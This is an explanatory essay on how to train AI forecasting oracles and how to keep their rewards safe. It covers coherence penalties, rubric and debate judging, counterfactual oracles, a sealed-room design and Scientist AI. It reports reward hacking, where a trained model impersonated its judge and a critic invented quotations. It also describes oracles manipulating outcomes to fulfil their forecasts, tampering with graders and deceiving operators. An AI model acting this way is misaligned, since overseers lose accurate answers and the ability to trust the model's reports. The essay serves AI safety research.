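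Coherence also permits less extreme errors, including errors about policy. The oracle in the carbon tax example gave emissions a 60% chance of halving with the tax and 40% without it. Suppose it had said 30% with the tax and 50% without. The overall forecast would still be 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 50%, or 45%, so both versions are coherent (provided the forecasts of the two events happening together change to match). One implies that the tax helps and the other that it does harm, and Congress couldn't tell from coherence alone which was right.

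### Too many outcomes, and too much logic

Checking a large set of answers for coherence can take an infeasible amount of computation. The linear program is fast relative to the number of possible outcomes, but that number grows exponentially. Ten unrelated yes/no events have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of outcomes, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Andrews and Sarkar kept the number small by sorting each day's stock return into four ranges and looking at most four days ahead, which gives 4⁴ = 256 outcomes. Thirty days would give more than 10¹⁸.

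Cleverer methods avoid listing every outcome, but they don't remove the difficulty. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that deciding whether probabilities assigned to logical statements are coherent is the same problem as probabilistic satisfiability. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) shows why this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even when every stated probability is 1, one must decide whether a list of statements can all be true together, which is a standard hard problem in computer science.

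Full coherence also requires an oracle to know every logical consequence of what it believes. Suppose a developer asks whether a climate program, run on particular inputs, will print a figure above 30. The program and its inputs already determine the answer, so a perfectly coherent oracle must be certain of it without running the program. If the oracle gave a reasonable answer of 70%, anyone who had run the program could bet against the oracle and be sure to win. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that the philosopher Ellery Eells objected to de Finetti's standard on these grounds, since a bettor can guarantee a win by knowing just one logical fact that the forecaster doesn't.

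*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the standard by limiting the bettors. Its forecaster sets daily prices for tickets on logical and mathematical statements, while a slow process proves more and more of them. A bettor counts only if a computer can work out their strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Such a bettor exploits the forecaster if their possible winnings grow without limit while their possible losses stay bounded. For example, a forecaster who prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, even after seeing the proof, loses 50 cents a day to anyone who keeps buying. A forecaster whom no such bettor can exploit is a logical inductor.

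This standard also penalises mistakes about statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved separately. If their tickets cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10. A bettor who could keep buying at those prices would exploit the forecaster.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the standard. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of bettors into one, limiting each one's budget and giving less weight to those added later. It then searches for prices at which the combined bettor can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The gains over all days add up to at most 1, so no bettor on the list can win without limit. Such prices always exist because the bettors must change their orders smoothly as prices change, without suddenly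 switching from buying to selling.

The resulting prices become coherent in the limit and often reflect patterns long before proofs are found. But Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and prove that no computable formula can bound how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each provable statement. The useful part for training an oracle is the idea of a bettor with limited abilities. A developer can choose a manageable set of related questions and penalise only incoherence among the answers to them.

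### Turning the measure into a penalty

Andrews describes how to do this in three steps. First, a program divides some part of the future into a small number of outcomes and generates questions about combinations of them, such as whether it will rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York. The model then answers each question. Finally, the linear program computes the arbitrage profit, which becomes the penalty. This method needs no labels from people because the way the program builds the questions from the outcomes determines how the questions are logically related.

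The penalty is zero only for coherent answers and changes smoothly enough to reward partial progress. It applies to the set of answers as a whole, so a developer using the reinforcement learning described earlier would have to compare whole sets. Suppose one attempt gave the two narrow stock ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 and the wide range 0.82, while another gave 0.40, 0.38 and 0.78. Training would favour the second attempt, even though the mistake in the first might be in any of its three answers.

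Andrews suggests keeping the model in one role throughout a batch, since it isn't clear that answers from different roles should agree. The batch should also include the same question in different words, so that the penalty increases if rewording changes the answer. A second model could search for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar adversary because a model might otherwise learn to satisfy familiar checks without forecasting any better.

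The adversary doesn't help against the forecaster who is certain of one absurd future, because that forecaster never contradicts itself. Inventing a single detailed future and answering 0 or 1 accordingly may even be easier to learn than forecasting. Andrews therefore proposes adding the penalty to other training signals rather than training on it alone. For example, a developer could train an oracle on the Brier score for questions that resolve within months and add the arbitrage profit on questions about 2060. Real outcomes would then penalise absurd certainty on the near questions, and the arbitrage penalty would discourage contradictions on the distant ones.

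## Rewarding good reasoning as judged by people or models

Two oracles can give Congress opposite but coherent forecasts about a carbon tax. A legislator choosing between them would ask for their reasons. One oracle might have estimated how quickly power companies close coal plants when coal gets more expensive, and said where the estimate could be wrong, while the other might have repeated a lobbyist's press release. An economist could compare the two analyses now, even though no outcome will ever settle which forecast is right.

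Grading the argument can also be useful on questions that do resolve, because a lucky guess earns no reward. If an oracle says 90% after misreading a deadline, and the event happens anyway, a reward based on the outcome reinforces the misreading. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions. They found overstated evidence, faulty logic and probabilities that changed without good reason, but the attempts with these errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without.

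Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. It could also mean that the errors graders notice have little effect on accuracy. Training an oracle to avoid those errors would then improve its arguments but not its forecasts.

### Predicting what people would conclude after long thought

A developer could reward an oracle for predicting what people would conclude about the tax after a month of reading and discussion. Since a month of work per label is expensive, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many quick ones. People's first answers to very easy or very hard questions barely change with more thought, so a model that recognises such questions can learn from the quick judgments. The research organisation Ought, which ran the project with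 Oxford researchers, saw it as a step towards training fast models to predict human judgments that improve as people get more help making them (*Predicting Slow Judgments*).

Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. For these, participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes. Other questions were about whether politicians' statements were true. For these, participants could use a search engine and had up to eight minutes in total. The researchers then hid most of the slow judgments and tested how well algorithms could predict them.

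On the estimation questions, predicting 50% every time gave a mean squared error of 0.138. The best algorithm reached 0.098 when trained with all the slow judgments and 0.112 with about 3% of them, so relying mostly on quicker judgments kept roughly two thirds of the improvement. But the most successful algorithms ignored the wording of the questions and relied on other judgments of the same question, so they are useless for a question that nobody has judged yet.

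Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. The extra minutes changed people's answers less than hoped, differences between people were hard to separate from noise, and the dataset had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for their models to learn from the text. Today's language models would probably overcome the last problem.

Better models wouldn't remove the gap between what people conclude and what is true. Evans and colleagues also tested a predictor that was given every correct answer and predicted that everyone would choose it with certainty. Its error was 0.216, far higher than the error from predicting 50% every time. An oracle rewarded for matching these judgments would therefore lose reward by stating the truth confidently. People would make fewer mistakes with a month instead of four minutes, but the oracle would still learn to reproduce the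 mistakes that remained.

### Written criteria scored by a model

A rubric is a list of written criteria with a scale for each, and a language model can apply it thousands of times a day. Chai and colleagues used one to train a 35-billion-parameter forecaster. The forecaster searches the web and periodically writes its probabilities, evidence and remaining questions in a notebook. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the forecaster continues from the notebook. A separate model, GLM-5.2, grades each stretch of research between notebook entries. This judge isn't given the outcome and is instructed not to make its own forecast.

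| Heading | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when results become repetitive |
| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources, and not counting copies of one report as separate support |
| Inference | Keeping facts apart from assumptions, and considering the main rival scenario |
| Probability | Basing the number on a base rate, a market price or explicit scenarios, and changing it in proportion to new evidence |
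| History | Keeping conflicting evidence and uncertainty in the notebook without distortion |

Each of the five headings has three criteria scored 0, 1 or 2, so a stretch can earn up to 30 points. The reward is the share of those points it earns, so a stretch with 22 points gets 22/30, or 0.73. If the judge finds a fatal fault, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1 instead.

The model first learned to imitate 4,730 stretches of research that had passed a check for fabrication and similar errors. It then trained on rubric rewards for 680 questions, none of which had resolved when training took place. Chai and colleagues used two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. They then scored the forecasts against real outcomes:

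| Version | Brier score on ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score on Polymarket questions (126) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with notebook | not tested | 0.193 |
| Imitation only, with notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Rubric rewards added (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Rubric rewards added (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | not given | 0.134 |

This is good evidence that rewarding judged reasoning can improve forecasts. With PPO, the 35-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.5 and every other model in the comparison on both sets of questions. It's less certain how much the rubric contributed, because most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came from the notebook and the imitation stage. Without them, PPO with the same rubric made the model worse on those questions, although GRPO still helped. The comparison also includes no version trained on outcomes,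 so it doesn't show whether rewarding judged reasoning works better than rewarding outcomes.

The questions were also very different from those in policy advice. The Polymarket questions resolved within days, and those from ForecastBench within about two and a half weeks. The forecaster could look up market prices, which don't exist for the effects of a tax that Congress rejected, and a price counted as a sound basis for a probability under the rubric. One version raised its probability that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun" from 4% to 94% after finding plot details and a high price on Polymarket.

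Chai and colleagues also prove that a model would learn faster from an ideal grade than from an outcome. The ideal grade for a stretch of research is how much that research raises the expected final reward. Suppose a forecaster's honest forecast is 60% until it finds an article that justifies 80%. Its expected Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the ideal grade is 0.08. A reward based on the outcome, measured from the same expected loss of 0.24, would be +0.20 if the event happened and −0.40 if it didn't. These rewards also average 0.08, but only over many similar cases.

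A real judge's grades can be consistently biased, as market prices can. If a judge overrates every such stretch by 0.05, the squared error of its grades stays at 0.0025 however many are averaged. A single outcome has a squared error of 0.0576, but averaging 24 outcomes reduces that to 0.0024, slightly less than the judge's. Where there are too few similar outcomes to average, a developer is also least able to discover the judge's bias.

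### Arguing before a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, who gets the reward. This could help a judge who can't follow the whole argument. If an analysis has a thousand steps and one is wrong, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge only has to check that one. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the first paper on debate, in 2018, used this idea to argue that a human judge could supervise models on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But a proof that a judge could certify the right answer doesn't show that training will produce debaters who argue for it, and the 2026 paper calls for theorists to put learning at the centre of their work.

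Policy debates may also never reach a step that the judge can check. Two models arguing about a carbon tax might agree on everything except how quickly power companies would replace coal plants, and the judge may know no more about this than they do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3%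 to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

So debate gave people useful information that a lone advocate didn't, but they still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. If training used verdicts like these, the true side would win more often on average, but training would reinforce the false argument on any topic where most judges believed it. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

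Large-scale training would need far more verdicts than people can supply, so most judges would have to be models. Results with model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. When similar models deliberated as a panel, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

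*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. A computer could check the judge's verdicts. The critic improved them in three of five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

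A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. A critic of a carbon tax analysis might object that it overstates how strongly firms respond to prices. The judge can check whether the critic has described any cited study accurately, but would often have to take the rest on trust.

### When training works against the judge

Carro et al. and Elasky et al. measured how well judges assess models that were not trained to persuade them. An oracle trained on a judge's grades would learn any habit that raises those grades, whether or not it improves the answers.

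Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on grades from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the reward. The model's grades kept rising throughout training, while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

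Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded for correct answers peaked at 77.3%. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking.

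A developer who trains on mathematics can see when accuracy falls and stop training, but on the carbon tax question they would see only rising grades. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect on such questions than in mathematics.

Some rubrics directly reward the appearance of thoroughness. *Dr.Credit* (2026) bases 5% of its reward for models that write research reports on the number of searches and 5% on the length of the report, each up to a cap. A model can earn that 10% without finding anything useful. By contrast, the instructions for writing rubrics in *ARBOR* (2026) treat continued searching as a fault once the evidence is sufficient.

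Chai and colleagues told their judge not to reward length, the number of searches or the use of the rubric's vocabulary. Their model's average output still grew from 41,400 tokens (word fragments) to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. The extra reasoning may have been useful, since the forecasts improved. But training lasted only 136 updates, which may have been too few for the model to find the judge's weaknesses.

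The link between good reasoning and correct forecasts also seems weak before any such pressure is applied. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) has 345 resolved questions, each with a chart of the events that led to the outcome. It scores a forecaster's reasoning by how many of the five most important events the forecaster identified. Models that searched for evidence and drew their own charts identified 10.8% of these events when their forecasts were right and 8.0% when they were wrong. Without search, the figures were 5.1% and 4.7%. Having to draw a chart didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.4% with the chart and 68.8% without it.

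Errors in the reference charts may hide part of the link, because human reviewers accepted only 68% of the events they examined. Source quality was a better guide to whether a forecast was correct, with an average of 62.6% of sources turning out to be relevant for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. A developer might therefore do better to reward well-chosen evidence than a convincing causal story. Xu and colleagues also note that a model's conclusion needn't follow from the reasoning it displays, so the story may not be the basis for the forecast.

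### Checking the judge on questions that resolve

Supporters of judged reasoning can reply that a judge's reliability is measurable. A developer can have the judge grade forecasts on questions that will soon resolve, then check whether the forecasts with higher grades were more accurate. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) follows this approach for software agents on tasks such as online shopping. Its program tries out rubrics on tasks with known results, freezes the best one, and applies it where no result is available.

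The company UniPat AI does something similar for forecasting, according to Machine Heart's *Echo*. For each subject, language models propose rubrics, and the company's software refines them until they rank forecasters in nearly the same order as results on resolved questions do. In March 2026 the resulting model led UniPat's own leaderboard with 1034.2 points, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That lead is too small to be much evidence that the rubrics help.

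This kind of search can also succeed by luck. UniPat's leaderboard covered 12 models. If a developer tried 100 worthless rubrics on 12 models, the best rubric's ranking would typically have a correlation of about 0.7 with the true order. The chosen rubric therefore needs a second test on new questions. A poor result on that test still wouldn't show which criterion was at fault. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues describe eight ways rubrics fail and argue that overall results can't diagnose these failures.

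Checking the judge before training starts is also not enough. In Kenton's experiment, the judge stayed the same, but its verdicts became less reliable because the solutions changed. A developer would need to keep including questions that resolve soon, compare the judge's grades with the outcomes, and stop training when the grades no longer track accuracy. If the developer uses the outcomes only for this check and not in the reward, the oracle gets no extra reward for arguing more honestly on the questions that resolve soon than on the rest.

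For policy advice, the closest available check uses policies that some government adopted. A judge could grade analyses written before a carbon tax took effect, and the developer could compare the grades with what happened to emissions. There are few such cases, and leakage is a risk here too, because a judge model's training data may include how those policies turned out.

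## Keeping outcomes the oracle can affect out of its reward

An oracle graded by a judge can get more reward by influencing the judge. If it is graded on real outcomes instead, and people read its answer before the outcome is known, it can get more reward by influencing what those people do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable.

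In the toy model of a bank run, the oracle can lower its expected loss by making a run more likely. If it prints a forecast of 10%, the chance of a run is 10% and the expected Brier loss is 0.09. If it prints 100%, the chance rises to 94.6% and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest for any forecast. Training that scored printed forecasts would therefore favour the forecast most likely to ruin the bank, although nobody intended this.

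Some researchers look for scoring rules that still reward honest forecasts when the forecasts affect outcomes. Others, mostly in AI safety, want a simpler guarantee that nothing that happens because people read an answer can change the reward for it.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed an oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each question goes through four steps:

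1. A user asks about something measurable, and the oracle's answer goes into a sealed store.
2. The system makes a random draw that the oracle can't predict.
3. With a small probability, say 1%, the draw hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and pays the reward.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

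The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erasures count, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change F, which means that McCarthy's assumption holds in every case that earns a reward. The same goes for Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, a message that persuades its readers to release the oracle. It works only if somebody reads it, and by then the reward is already zero.

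Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. The table compares scoring the forecast after the newspaper prints it with scoring it only when it stays hidden.

| Forecast | Chance of a run if printed | Expected Brier loss, scored after printing | Expected Brier loss, scored while hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
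| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Hiding the scored forecasts changes the best answer from 100% to 20% and makes 100% the worst. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the world in which no one reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one.

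Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, the first company earned 25, the next 24, and so on down to 0. When it was public, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For example, if it correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 with the forecast hidden, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but this training does not lead the network to it.

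### Dai's reading: supervised learning on a random sample

Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the proposal as ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a model learns to match labels, and here the label is the outcome. The random draw picks the training cases after the oracle has answered. In those cases, the answer stays hidden until the label is fixed, so it can't affect the label. Training continues for as long as people use the oracle, which lets it adjust as the world changes.

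Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano to explain why the timing of the draw matters. Any question might turn out to be a training case, so there can be no noticeable difference between the questions the model trains on and those it answers for users. The oracle also can't influence past bank failures, but the banks of ten years ago differ from today's. The counterfactual oracle adds fresh cases from the questions people are asking now.

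Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine, so a capable enough oracle might tamper with it. Dai first replied that a locked store and a simple calculation of distance should be much harder to exploit than a human reader, but the discussion persuaded Dai that this defence was less complete than it had seemed. Training might produce a model that tries to reduce the real gap between its answer and the label, or one that tries to reduce the number the grader records. The two behave identically until there is a chance to tamper, so their scores don't show which one training has produced. Even a model that cared only about the real gap could try to change the label. To prevent that, training would have to produce a model that acts as if it had no influence over the label, even if it does.

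### Few scored answers, about an unread world

If the draw hides 1% of answers, the oracle learns from only 1% of its questions. To collect the 7,076 resolved questions that Turtel and colleagues trained on, it would have to answer about 707,600. Hiding 10% would cut that to about 70,760, but one user in ten would get no answer. A developer can reduce the problem by training the oracle on past questions first and using the hidden answers only to keep it up to date. Users would lose less if the developer hid only the answers to questions nobody cares about, but that would give up Christiano's guarantee, because the oracle could learn to recognise which questions count towards its reward.

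A harder objection is that the scored answers describe a world in which nobody read them. In the Covid example, if officials do nothing without a forecast, the oracle will predict a nearly certain outbreak. Officials who read this forecast will then impose social distancing and prevent the outbreak, so the forecast will be wrong.

The prediction still worked as a warning, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. But a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare needs to know what will happen after the officials react, and the counterfactual oracle would lead it to prepare for an outbreak that never comes.

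Printing an honest answer can also do harm. If the chance of a run on the bank were 70% without a forecast, the oracle would say 70%, and printing that would raise the chance to about 72%. The design removes the oracle's reward for causing a run, but depositors can still panic over the forecast.

Erasing the oracle's answer also doesn't supply outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. For a carbon tax, some government would have to adopt the tax after an erasure without having seen the oracle's advice.

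### Several oracles reading the same news

A commenter on Dai's post describes how the design could fail if several companies adopted it independently. Suppose a morning paper and an evening paper each print forecasts from their own oracle, and 1% of each oracle's answers are hidden. When the morning oracle's answer is hidden, depositors still read the evening forecast 99% of the time. Each oracle therefore learns to predict how depositors react to the other's forecast.

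If depositors react to either forecast as in the toy model, an evening forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance of a run, so the morning oracle learns to forecast 71.8%. That forecast produces a 73.8% chance, which the evening oracle then learns to forecast, and both forecasts gradually rise towards 90%. If both had started at 20%, they would have drifted down to 10%. Neither oracle gains by manipulating depositors, but together they still arrive at the self-fulfilling forecasts that the design was supposed to exclude.

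The remedy is to use a single random draw to decide whether all the oracles' answers are hidden. One company could arrange this for its own systems, but rival companies would have to agree to it. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to ask a second oracle a question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

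### Oracles that look beyond the current question

Giving the oracle no reward for answers that people read removes its incentive to influence readers only if it is trying to earn reward on the current question alone. If it also tried to earn reward on later questions, it could use an answer that people read to make the outcomes of those questions easier to predict.

Some training methods would favour such behaviour. A commenter named Ofer imagines an algorithm that scrambles a model's weights after every failure and leaves them unchanged after every success. If the algorithm runs long enough, it should end up with a model that keeps succeeding, which the model could do by arranging easy questions in advance. A developer who trained many versions of an oracle and kept those with the best long-run records would similarly favour this behaviour.

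Another comment in the discussion argues that ordinary training, which adjusts the model slightly after each scored question, should remove any habit of giving up reward now to gain more later. The reply is that a model trained to plan ahead within an episode may keep planning past the episode's end, especially in the real world, where one episode's effects spill into the next. The model would then have learned an unwanted habit that training never rewarded.

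### Ten years under seal

Suppose a city asks in December 2026 how many of its homes will flood in 2036, and the draw hides the answer, which must then stay hidden until the end of 2036. Until then, the city can't ask another oracle, and presumably can't ask about 2035 either, since that answer would reveal much of the same information. One city in a hundred would have to plan a decade of flood defences without an oracle's help.

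The other ninety-nine would get forecasts for a city that has no forecast. If such a city would build no sea wall, the oracle predicts the flooding without one. That prediction may be an excellent reason to build a wall, but the city still wouldn't know how many homes will flood once the wall is there. A forecast for the tide gauge wouldn't have this problem, because the sea will rise by the same amount whether or not the city reads the forecast.

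Learning would be even slower than in the ten-year version of Han and colleagues' daily loop, because the system would hide and eventually score only five of its 500 questions a day.

The delay needn't give the oracle more influence, since an answer affects nothing while it is sealed. But the grading system could fail during those ten years. Dai warns that an oracle might predict that a hostile group or another AI will seize control of its reward. The answer with the highest reward would then be whatever the future controller wanted. Because the oracle can't tell which answers will stay hidden, it would give its readers the same answers.

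*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which users see every answer. The oracle uses a model of the world to work out which answer would score best if nobody read it, so answers are erased only in the model. Nobody has to wait years for the outcome, but the model must already be good at predicting what would happen if the answer went unread.

### An operator in a sealed room

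Another way to avoid the wait is to settle the reward before the answer can affect anything outside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. The system chooses its text to maximize reward in the current episode, and nothing the operator does with its advice after leaving the room can change that reward.

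This works only if the system believes it. It might instead suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the system's experience just as well as the correct one.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make such theories less likely from the start. The system multiplies each theory's initial weight by βˡ, where l is the number of memory cells the theory needs to compute what happens during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A theory in which outside events affect the reward has to model the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more cells. With β = 0.5, twenty extra cells cut a theory's weight by a factor of about a million.

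The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. If so, the probability that the system eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the system will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes. The system consults the mentor less and less over time.

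This design doesn't use outcomes to set the reward. The operator has to grade a forecast for 2036 before the door opens, and can't even search the web to check it, because a query would carry information out of the room. The design therefore has all the difficulties of judged reasoning. The system gains by being convincing, and accuracy helps only as far as the operator can recognise it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the system in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal, as in debate. They think deception inside the room is tolerable because a system with no use for power outside the room leaves people free to find mistakes and try again. That is reasonable for a forecast about this quarter, but people may not discover a mistake in a forecast about 2036 for ten years.

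The system is also far too demanding to build, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of theories. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments for the period before that.

### Scientist AI: learning from a fixed record

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose needs neither hidden answers nor an operator. Its training aims at Bayesian beliefs, which come from giving every theory a starting probability and then raising or lowering it according to how well the theory explains the data. In the 2025 version, a theory's starting probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. A forecast is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their updated probabilities.

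Suppose outsiders can't see whether the bank's loans have gone bad, and the evidence so far suggests a 25% chance that they have. The chance of a run is 50% if the loans are bad and 10% if they are sound. The forecast is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%.

Now the bank's chairman announces that the loans are sound. The training data record only that the chairman said so, and the oracle has to infer whether it is true. If a chairman with sound loans would certainly say this, and one with bad loans would say it 80% of the time, the chance of bad loans falls only to 21% and the forecast to 18%. A model trained to imitate text might have repeated the chairman's claim.

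Bengio and colleagues (2026) require a training loss that is zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian beliefs for a fixed set of data. The network can answer directly or average over possible hidden causes, such as bad loans, that a second network suggests. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), the training penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities of these hidden causes, so a well-trained network should give the same answer both ways. If the direct answer was 35% and the average was 20%, training could start correcting the network before anyone knew what happened to the bank. Coherence alone would allow absurd answers, but this loss also ties the answers to the recorded data.

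No update to the network may depend on the effects of a published answer. Developers also may not choose between versions of the network by comparing how their published forecasts turned out. They can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records, never as a reward for the network that made the forecasts.

The network still learns to predict the effects of publication. A user can ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 10%, if it prints 90%, or if it prints nothing. In the toy model, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Separate code chooses among them using a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule favours the safest outcome, the code picks 10%. When no forecast would come true, as in the Covid example, the code can publish the one that comes closest or withhold the answer. Scientist AI could give accurate forecasts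 of a world in which people read them, which the counterfactual oracle can't do. But whoever writes the rule still has to decide how much risk of a run to accept.

Users can also pose the counterfactual oracle's question without hiding anything, by asking what would happen if the system deleted its answer immediately. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that this scenario must be consistent with the data. If the data rule it out, its probability is zero and the forecast becomes zero divided by zero, so training can't favour one answer over another.

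A question about 2036 needs no special treatment, because training never waits for the outcome. The 2026 paper requires that the same causes operate in the past and the future, so that a network can learn about future floods from old ones. The drawback is that outcomes can't correct the network within a training run. If the data and the starting probabilities lead to an underestimate of how fast ice sheets melt, more computing power only brings the network closer to that underestimate.

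All real networks will fall short of the Bayesian ideal, so the safety argument has to cover them too. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous network is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained ones with a similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

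They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training never rewards harm. Given both numbers, the theorem is simple arithmetic, but nobody can calculate either one in practice. Experiments could show that an estimate of R is too low but couldn't confirm that it is right.

Building the system would also mean giving up pretrained language models, which all the outcome-trained forecasters described earlier started from. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from one because it may have absorbed human aims along with human text. The system would also need ordinary text converted into records of who said what. The 2026 paper states what this conversion must achieve but gives no finished method.

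## Does skill on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones?

An oracle trained on questions that resolve quickly can be trusted about 2060 only if whatever makes it accurate over 90 days also makes it accurate over decades. If it does, the short-range questions that developers can already score in bulk are enough to train on; otherwise, adding more of them won't help.

The case for carry-over is that much of forecasting is the same at any range. A good forecaster starts from how often similar things happen, weighs the evidence and doesn't overreact to the news. Where a risk is steady, the rest is arithmetic. If a country has a chance f of testing a nuclear weapon in any one year, its chance of doing so within T years is

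1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A risk that stays at 2% a year comes to about 40% over 25 years, so a forecaster who is right about next year's risk can also be right about the risk over the next 25 years.

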